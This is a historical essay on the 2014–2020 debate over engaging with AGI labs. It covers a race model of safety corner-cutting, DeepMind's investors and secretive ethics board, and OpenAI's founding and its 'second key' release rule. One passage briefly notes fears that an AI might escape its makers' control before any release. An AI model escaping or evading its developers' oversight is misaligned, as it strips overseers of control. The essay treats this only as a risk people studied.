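# The 2014–2020 debate over working with AGI labs: influence or legitimacy for a race

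## The labs, the people worried about them, and why a race was feared

Between 2014 and 2020 a small circle of researchers, philanthropists and investors argued over whether to work with the labs whose stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what people can do. In these years the labs were chiefly DeepMind and OpenAI. Nearly everyone in the circle thought AGI could cause a catastrophe if its builders were careless or unlucky. Some of them invested in a lab, gave it a grant, advised it, took a job there or joined its board in order to influence what it did. Others thought this strengthened the labs, and that stronger labs would race each other.

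Some of them thought there was little time. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance above 10% that by 2036 AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution had. He was much less sure what to do about how governments and companies might behave before then. His foundation wanted to build a field of experts on that question, but he admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this field".

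The evidence for what people thought is uneven. Some of the arguments appeared in print or in talks at the time. Others were made in private emails that became public years later, several through lawsuits. The rest is recollection, and people may remember having firmer doubts than they did about a company that has since become very powerful.

### The parties between 2014 and 2017

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its founders meant it partly as a rival to Google.

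The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had worried about the problem since before either lab existed, and had at first meant to build AI itself. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006 its declared purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2014 it had its present name and worked mainly on alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded at Oxford University in 2005, was directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a much wider public.

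Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied much of the money. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists grants in 2017 of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The foundation also funded work at FHI and academic groups under Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Dewey listed people at OpenAI and DeepMind among its technical advisers.

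The people worried about AGI were connected to the people building it. One foundation funded both MIRI and OpenAI, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI eight times as much as MIRI.

### How people engaged

Before Google bought DeepMind, people who feared AGI had invested in it, which gave them a stake and the attention of its founders. A grant buys no shares, so a donor who wants influence has to negotiate for it. Open Philanthropy later did this in 2017, when its $30 million grant to OpenAI brought a seat on the board. Dewey called the grant unusual because it was an active partnership rather than funding for what OpenAI would have done anyway. He added that it was too early to know what results to expect.

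Other people engaged by going to work in the labs, either on safety teams or on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. The large AI companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 and invited civil society groups to join. The safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI also did joint research on a method in which a person rates an AI system's behaviour and the system learns from the ratings. Open Philanthropy had no direct part in that project, but Dewey singled it out because the two labs' safety researchers were cooperating even though the labs were in theory competitors for AGI.

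### The two claims

People who favoured engagement began by asking what would happen without a particular grant, hire or lab. DeepMind already existed and had Google's money. If AGI was coming anyway, its safety would depend on choices inside a handful of organisations about how much to test, what to publish and when to stop. A board member could vote on those choices and a respected researcher on the staff would at least be heard, while outsiders had no vote. The labs were also the place to learn how advanced systems behave, which anyone hoping to make them safe would need to know. Supporters of engagement therefore thought that staying out would leave safety, governance and timing to people who worried about them less.

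The critics focused on what the lab gained. Money and talent help a lab's capabilities research even when the donor or recruit cares only about safety, since the lab can spend its own funds elsewhere. Support from people known for caution also gives a lab legitimacy with recruits, officials and the public. And a stronger lab gives every other lab a reason to hurry. The supporters' gains were less certain, because a board can outvote one member, a manager can overrule a researcher, and a donor has little influence over a lab once it has the money.

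Both claims rest on the idea of a race, in which developers cut safety work because they fear that a rival will finish first. Dewey said that whatever a developer spends on making systems safer, it does not spend on racing. The idea of a race had already been expressed mathematically by then.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to examine what makes a race to build the first AI more or less dangerous. FHI issued it in October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The work came from people worried about AI, and Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* announcement.

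In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

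A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as one team cuts its precautions a little, the others respond by cutting theirs, and the cycle repeats.

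In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. Every team then picks the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and since winning is worth *se* more than losing, it gains ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, so it also has an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), with a ceiling of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because skill then matters more in the race and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

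The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. Working them out for enmity 1 and µ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Most people would expect the rise from left to right. The rise from top to bottom surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who called it "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so a dangerous winner requires all the teams to be weak at once. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. As µ grows, the chance of a close runner-up shrinks much more slowly than the chance that every team is weak.

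Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, since a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat several others. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Where µ and enmity are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, though teams that know no capabilities at all are still the safest.

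### Lead and enmity

For the quarrel over the labs, the most useful case is the one in which everyone can see who is in front. Only the top two teams matter then. Write Δ for the leader's lead in capability, and suppose that the leader has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is what the attempt is worth. If it concedes instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up is indifferent when

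*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader invites a challenge if it chooses more safety than that, and takes an unnecessary risk if it chooses less, since it would have won anyway. So the front team's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but instead of the algebra used here they argue in one line that, at that point, the gain from winning no longer compensates the second team for the extra danger.

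These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster six times in ten. A leader that tried for 0.5 would lose to a runner-up with safety just under 0.1. The runner-up would accept that risk because, at enmity 1, even a one-in-ten chance of success is better than watching a rival succeed. If a new, well-funded lab then comes within 0.2 of the leader, safety falls to 0.2 and disaster follows eight times in ten. If the newcomer is also on good terms with the leader, so that enmity halves to 0.5, safety returns to 0.4.

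Both critics and supporters of engagement could use that arithmetic. Critics argued that each new or stronger lab shortens the lead. Supporters could answer that board seats, joint research and friendships across labs reduce enmity, and that halving the enmity makes up for halving the lead.

The formula is less favorable to the supporters than the example suggests, though. Good relations multiply the effect of a lead but cannot replace one. If two teams are exactly level, the front team's safety is zero at any enmity above zero. Relations also have to improve as labs are added. Over many races, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so a third team shortens it from µ/3 to µ/4, and enmity has to fall by a quarter to keep the danger the same. (That is exact when no possible lead is long enough for full safety.) The critics' charge doesn't apply to every new lab either,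 because a lab that never gets near the front changes nothing, and one that pulls far ahead would lengthen the lead. It applies to a lab with enough money and talent to come close to the leader, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders hoped to build.

Armstrong and colleagues also gave practical advice that does not fit wholly in either camp. They suggested encouraging groups to merge, to reduce the number of teams, and building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, to lower enmity. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they wrote. They were more hesitant about information. Their results often favour secrecy, but they noted in a footnote that secrecy hinders trust and any agreement that depends on it.

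### What the model leaves out

The game has one round, and the winner takes everything. Teams in the game cannot merge or sign a treaty, although its inventors recommend both, and no regulator or court punishes a reckless winner. The game also assumes that disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out when it restates the model.

Two further simplifications matter more for the argument over engagement. The teams in the model get their capability at random, whereas real labs buy much of it with money and staff, which donors and recruits supply. The teams also all want the same things, and none is especially careful, so the model leaves out the hope that the right people might reach AGI first, which moved many supporters of OpenAI.

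Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing as OpenAI staff, gave the fullest examination of these limits in the period in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thanked Shulman, among others, for comments. They agreed with the 2013 paper that close front-runners make the problem worse, and they expected greater enmity to do the same. But they doubted that AI development has a finishing line. They thought it might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, and that being first might not be worth much, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. They also argued that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

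In place of a single number for enmity, Askell and colleagues put a firm's expectations about the other side. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a rival's being careful. Let *a* be what the firm gets if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if neither takes care. Being careful pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the kind of race they had in mind, anything that raises *p* helps, so engagement might do some good even if no lab's lead changes. A board member or a joint project can give one lab reason to believe that another is taking precautions. Repeated interaction also helps, because a firm that will face its rival again can reward care and punish cheating. Askell and colleagues therefore thought one-round games make the outlook seem worse than it is. They worked for a company whose existence critics blamed for the race,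 but their point about repeated games is a standard one.

Other modellers soon divided the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams earn income from their products during the race and choose in every round whether to work safely. Unsafe teams move faster and take a larger share of the market, but they earn nothing from a product if someone discovers they were unsafe.

Of the 2013 results, the one about information has held up least well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose, over time, how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace, which is close to the reverse of the 2013 finding. In a single round, knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners, but over many rounds, firms need to see each other's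 progress to tell whether the other is holding back.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern that developers who fall behind in a race will take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a short, stylised race pushed participants toward unsafe choices. This finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a preregistered test, and the study covered only risks to the individual player, whereas the fear about AGI is of a disaster for everyone.

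### Talk of a race

All this work treats the race as a fact about the developers' situation, but developers act on their beliefs about rivals, which come partly from what people say. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But the framing concerned them, so they looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at its conference. According to the notice for the paper, the Partnership on AI sponsored the prize.

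Talk of a race can bring one on. A lab that hears from all sides that its rivals are racing will expect them to skimp on safety, which gives it a reason to skimp too. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the talk lowers *p*. In the older model, it raises enmity, and it may also raise the number of teams if governments or investors conclude that they need a team of their own. In 2019, Askell and colleagues warned against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric" about AI because it could become self-fulfilling. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), thought that a race makes precautions and dialogue between companies less likely, whether it is real or only a story.

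The same worry now attaches mainly to the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke it into doing so. Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further than he and Cave did in their 2018 abstract. He calls the story of a US–Chinese race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and a co-author of his, who quotes the phrase in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, adds that the story could fulfil itself. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy.)

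The warning was awkward for both sides of the engagement debate. People who backed a new lab so that Google would not reach AGI alone were describing a race, and so were critics who replied that the new lab had started one. The 2013 paper itself uses the term "arms race" in its first sentence. Lab leaders could also use talk of a race to their advantage. According to Transformer, which relied on reporting by the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his own lab could not keep up without billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

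## Investing in DeepMind, and the ethics board Google agreed to

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it bought out at least two shareholders who had invested because they feared what the company was trying to build: Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. Their investment is an early case of engagement with an AGI lab, and a fairly easy one to test because the sale ended it within a few years of its start.

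Tallinn worried about AI before he owned any. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he found an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest of Yudkowsky's writings, and spent most of a year reading them. The two men later met and talked for four hours, after which Tallinn gave $5,000 to the institute that became MIRI. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. (Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that investing in DeepMind first ignited Tallinn's concern, but the company did not exist until 2010.)

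His investment fund did not invest in DeepMind's first funding round, but it bought shares in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also joined the board as a director representing investors. Accounts of the price Google paid range from $500 million to $600 million, so 1% would have been worth about $5 million to $6 million.

Musk said on CNBC in 2014, after the sale, that he had invested because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI, not because he was looking for a profit, a remark Fortune repeated in 2017. He told *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that the stake had given him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). Benzinga, a financial news site, summarises a 2023 *New York Times* report in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder,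 told Musk in 2012 that Musk's plan to colonise Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk was reportedly speechless and invested soon afterwards.

Keeping watch on DeepMind was a modest aim that required no shareholder votes, but Musk went further. He used what he had learned to warn the public, made a bid for DeepMind himself, and in 2015 helped found a rival. The stake he bought to watch DeepMind may therefore have contributed to the founding of another lab.

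### Tallinn's reasons, before and after 2020

Tallinn explained his reasoning more fully than Musk did, but mostly in interviews he gave after 2020, and his earlier remarks partly conflict with it. In a 2018 interview at the Effective Altruism Global conference, which the conference published as *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he said he backed "almost entirely nonprofits" rather than companies. He said that anyone who aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. He added that AGI companies typically promise to do fundamental research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, which "almost never works". He thought the most capable AI groups were in universities or in cordoned-off parts of large, cash-rich companies. DeepMind was by then one of those cordoned-off parts, but his remarks did not make a case for buying shares in an AGI start-up.

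In Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019), Tallinn vouched for the safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, whom he talked to often, but said it remained to be seen how well their organisations would integrate their efforts. He thought OpenAI was much better placed because people there had cared about safety from the start, whereas DeepMind "tacked this capability on later". He had sat on DeepMind's board in its early years, so this is fairly direct evidence that a director who worried about safety did not get it built into the company from the beginning. He was far harsher about Google Brain, Google's other AI group, which he said had no safety researchers and a culture that discouraged talking about safety. DeepMind did at least acquire a safety team, though its founders may deserve more of the credit for that than its investors.

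The argument people now associate with Tallinn seems not to have appeared in print until April 2021, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, released the podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*. He said there that he got the question "quite a bit", so he may have been giving the same answer for years.

People ask Tallinn why he invests in something he fears. He thought it was clear that the company would get the money even if he stayed out: "They will get money from others." He wanted his money to displace that of venture capital firms, which invest on behalf of pension funds, banks and endowments that can sue if a firm puts anything ahead of their profit. Someone investing his own fortune can give up the profit if the founders decide that, for instance, a military contract is a bad idea.

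He also valued the access, and some of his smaller investments were just "a ticket" to talk to people. He joked that he put money into AI companies so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and said he had actually done this. He saw his role as connecting the people building AI with the people worried about it.

Being around the labs also let him learn early how the work was going. He told Palladium about a DeepMind sceptic who had once felt AGI was at least 300 years off, because his experiments typically took a week to produce results, but who had since changed his mind.

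In about 2024 Tallinn gave a shorter version on the podcast Manifold. His strategy was to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care", while taking care not to accelerate the company. He said he was always a small investor for that reason. These aims are in tension, though, because a small stake displaces little money, while a large one makes it harder to avoid accelerating the company.

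### What a holder of 1% could do

Unless a private agreement gave Tallinn a veto, his 1% of DeepMind could not have stopped a risky project or the sale to Google. DeepMind was a British company, and British law lets shareholders settle ordinary matters by a simple majority. The most important decisions, such as rewriting the company's constitution, need three quarters of the votes, so it takes more than a quarter to block one. In a takeover, a buyer who wins over the holders of 90% of the shares can force the rest to sell.

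Tallinn's board seat gave him more information and influence than his shares did, because a director sees the company's accounts, hears its plans and votes on them. But a director must also promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. This duty limited his freedom to forgo profits, which he later said people investing their own money had. The fund through which he bought his shares may have limited it further, since any other investors in it might have wanted a return.

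Tallinn has never claimed to control the companies he invests in. When Manifold's host asked whether he had gone to the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI company he invested in, and told him to stop, he said he didn't try "because that wouldn't work". His argument depends on founders who already want to be careful. A friendly shareholder doesn't stand in their way, and enough of them together might protect the founders from investors who would. The relevant figure is therefore the combined share held by friendly investors, and in the 2021 podcast he spoke of bringing in others who did not have to maximise profit. DeepMind's owners were mixed in this respect. The LittleSis database lists Tallinn and Musk, but also the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures.

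Google then bought out all of DeepMind's investors at once. The early investors made a return of 5,000%, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* in the magazine *1843*. Tallinn's investment may have displaced money from other investors, but DeepMind now had a single shareholder, which was a listed corporation.

This undermined his reasoning less than it might seem, because Google was rich enough to be patient. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, which few groups of private investors would have covered. A company with such a parent has less need to rush out a product than one that must keep raising money. This fits what Tallinn said in 2018 about cordoned-off parts of large companies. But DeepMind had this advantage only as long as Google was willing to be patient.

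### The ethics board

DeepMind's founders seem to have understood this, because they asked for a commitment that would bind Google. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Neither company mentioned the board when announcing the sale, and the public learned of it from a leak to the technology news site *The Information*. According to the leaked account, DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would draw up rules for how Google could use the technology.

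Early readers who feared AI disagreed about what this meant. One saw the need to push Google for an ethics board as a sign that the company did not take the danger seriously. Another replied that Google's agreement could just as well be a good sign. There was also doubt that an ethics board would consider human extinction at all. Outside this group, the ethicist Patrick Lin expected even less. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes him as saying that an ethics board should "merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook.

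For several years, almost nothing more about the board became public. Senior people at DeepMind confirmed that it existed and cited it as proof that the company was a leader on ethics. But The Guardian reported in January 2017 that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked DeepMind and Google several times in three years and received one answer on the record.

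Hodson's account is the most detailed, and it relies on anonymous sources. One source familiar with the transaction said Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted the contract, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

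If that account is right, the board had far more power than Lin thought appropriate, but over AGI, which did not yet exist. The board could therefore have been real and had nothing to decide before 2020. Much would also depend on who decided whether a system counted as AGI, which nobody disclosed. With the three founders on it, the board looks better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than to protecting the public from DeepMind. An outsider worried about the founders' own judgment would have gained little from it.

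One argument for keeping the names secret is that a board can't collapse over controversial members if nobody knows who they are. In 2019 Google created a separate advisory council on AI, which was to have eight members and meet four times that year. Google named the members, several proved controversial, and it cancelled the council after little more than a week (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

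However, that doesn't explain why DeepMind would not say whether its ethics board had met. The secrecy was a problem for anyone who hoped that engagement would calm a race, because rivals who couldn't tell whether the board had ever met had little reason to believe that DeepMind was taking care.

### What survived the sale

After Google acquired DeepMind, Tallinn no longer had shares or a directorship, but he kept his contacts there. Five years later he was still talking to its safety researchers, and he praised them in an interview. If the aim of investing was to know the people and hear early how the work was going, his 1% stake helped considerably.

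Formal oversight is harder to judge. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, set up an independent panel to review the company's work in British hospitals, which required access to patients' records. Google announced its own health division in November 2018. By April 2019 it was dissolving the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which relied on the *Wall Street Journal*. This shows how easily a parent company can end oversight that a subsidiary has set up for itself, but the panel was separate from the ethics board, and its dissolution does not prove that Google would have ignored a signed contract about AGI.

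The founders apparently wanted more protection than the agreement gave them. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let it go, without success. The founders may have had several motives, but they would have had less reason to try if they had felt sure of the agreement.

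Hodson thought that Hassabis's real hold over Google came from his employees. Many felt closer to him and his mission than to the parent company, and Google preferred to have them working for DeepMind than for Facebook or Apple. As of 2019, Google had not interfered much. That kind of influence survives a sale, but it belonged to Hassabis and his staff, not to the shareholders who had hoped to make DeepMind safer.

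### Whether the money helped DeepMind to start

Critics of engagement can say that all this covers the benefits of investing but leaves out the harm, which is that people worried about AI helped to start the first AGI lab. The best evidence is how Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI that Thiel funded. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the talk was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. Thiel became his first large investor, supplying £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread the fear of AGI, helped to make the connection, according to a summary of Hagey in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

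The investments are weaker evidence for the charge. Thiel's foundation gave to MIRI, but in 2009 he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. Tallinn's fund invested only after DeepMind had other backers.

Tallinn again replies that the company would have found the money elsewhere. That depends on how easily the funding round fills. If a company wants $65 million and has more than enough willing investors, a million dollars from an investor worried about AI replaces a million from someone else. The company raises no extra money, but its owners are slightly more concerned about safety as a group. If the round is short of money, the worried investor's million adds to the total, and the company can hire people it could not otherwise have paid.

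DeepMind's third round was close to the second case. It aimed to raise $65 million, according to the newsletter Blockworks, which also draws on Mallaby's book. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, went back on a promise of $10 million when the round was nearly complete. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll. "That was deeply scary," he told Mallaby. A replacement did turn up, as Tallinn's argument predicts, but only just, and this was one of the two rounds in which Tallinn's own fund invested. (Hodson says that DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold itself to Google. Both accounts can be true if the sale came after the round had closed.)

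Money was probably hardest to replace at the beginning, when few investors would have taken a plan to build AGI seriously. The objection is therefore stronger against the people who made the early introductions than against Tallinn, whose 1% stake would probably have gone to someone else.

Tallinn's own verdict has grown more pessimistic. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), because the labs he had funded were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. By then he had also led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with always being a small investor, and he admitted that a new safety-minded lab was also "proliferation". In April 2026 he told Manifold that he did not think he could make an AI company do something it did not want to do. He also recalled that Hassabis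 had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to work on safety, much as a front-runner can in the 2013 race model. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI and then other labs appeared.

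## The founding of OpenAI as a rival to Google, 2015

After Google bought DeepMind, people who feared AGI had no shares in the leading lab and no investor's seat on its board. Some of them decided to build their own lab. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed the idea to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

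Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk. He thought Y Combinator could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if the project succeeded. The lab would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

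A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The lab would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

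The founders feared both an AGI that nobody could control and one that Google controlled. In November Musk suggested calling the lab Freemind, to mark it as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman's plan in June had been to use AGI for "individual empowerment", because he thought the future would be safest if many people had the technology. Critics of the plan first attacked this idea that wide distribution would make AGI safer.

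### The second key

According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman suggested a Safety Board in October 2015. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, a phrase that recalls the two keys that separate officers must turn to launch a nuclear missile. Altman and Musk would be the first two members, and three more might join over the following year. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

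By 20 November the plan no longer included the separate board. Altman now proposed an ordinary board of directors made up of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep-learning researcher at Google whom they were recruiting. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would mention the rule. Musk objected to Y Combinator's part in the structure and to paying researchers in its stock, but not to the rule on releases.

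On paper, Altman's rule went further than DeepMind's ethics board. It would have covered any dangerous release from the first day, whereas the board's powers, as far as is known, concerned only AGI. But requiring a second approval protects people only if someone independent gives it. Under the November plan, that power would belong to two founders and the lab's top scientist, who would choose the outsiders who joined them.

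The rule also applied only to releases, so a board with that power could stop the lab from publishing a dangerous system but would have no special say over whether or how fast to build one. Some people feared that an AI might escape its makers' control, and that could happen before any release.

### What the public heard

OpenAI's founders announced the lab on 11 December 2015, during the week of the field's largest conference. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text the same day. The founders described a nonprofit with no need to make money for anyone. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that the backers had put up $1 billion and that the lab would make its advances publicly available. According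 to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), the backers included Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, who had also been DeepMind's first large investor.

The announcement's tone was friendly, and some of the founders meant it. Greg Brockman, the engineer who drafted it, told Musk that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk was thinking more about the competition. He wanted a much bigger funding figure than $100 million so that the lab would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

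OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI gave everyone another $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

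Nobody outside could read these exchanges then, or for years afterwards:

| Text | Written | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's email about Google | 25 May 2015 | Through Musk's lawsuit, begun in 2024 |
| Altman's plan with five governors | 24 June 2015 | Through the same lawsuit |
| "Second key" email | October 2015 | 29 April 2026, as a trial exhibit |
| Rule on the board's consent | 20 November 2015 | December 2024, by OpenAI |
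| Launch announcement | 11 December 2015 | The same day |
| Sutskever's email on becoming less open | 2 January 2016 | March 2024, by OpenAI |

The lawsuit is *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. Fortune (2024) covered the first batch of emails that OpenAI released in its defence, and OpenAI (2024) published the second as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, but the two sides picked many of them to win an argument about money and control. Fortune reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

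### "Should AI Be Open?"

MIRI publicly welcomed the new lab, but the psychiatrist Scott Alexander was alarmed. On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, he published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which had many readers who worried about AI.

He began with the founders' answers to the journalist Steven Levy, who had asked whether an open lab would empower a Dr. Evil. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and he expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. Altman thought it would be far worse if one AI was vastly more powerful than everything else and went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. Musk also thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman said anything the group developed would be available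 to everyone, even if it surpassed human intelligence.

Alexander thought they were worried about the wrong villain. He wrote that people had no right to expect that anyone at all could control the first superintelligent AI. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would test his AI for as long as it took, and Dr. Amoral, who just wanted to finish first.

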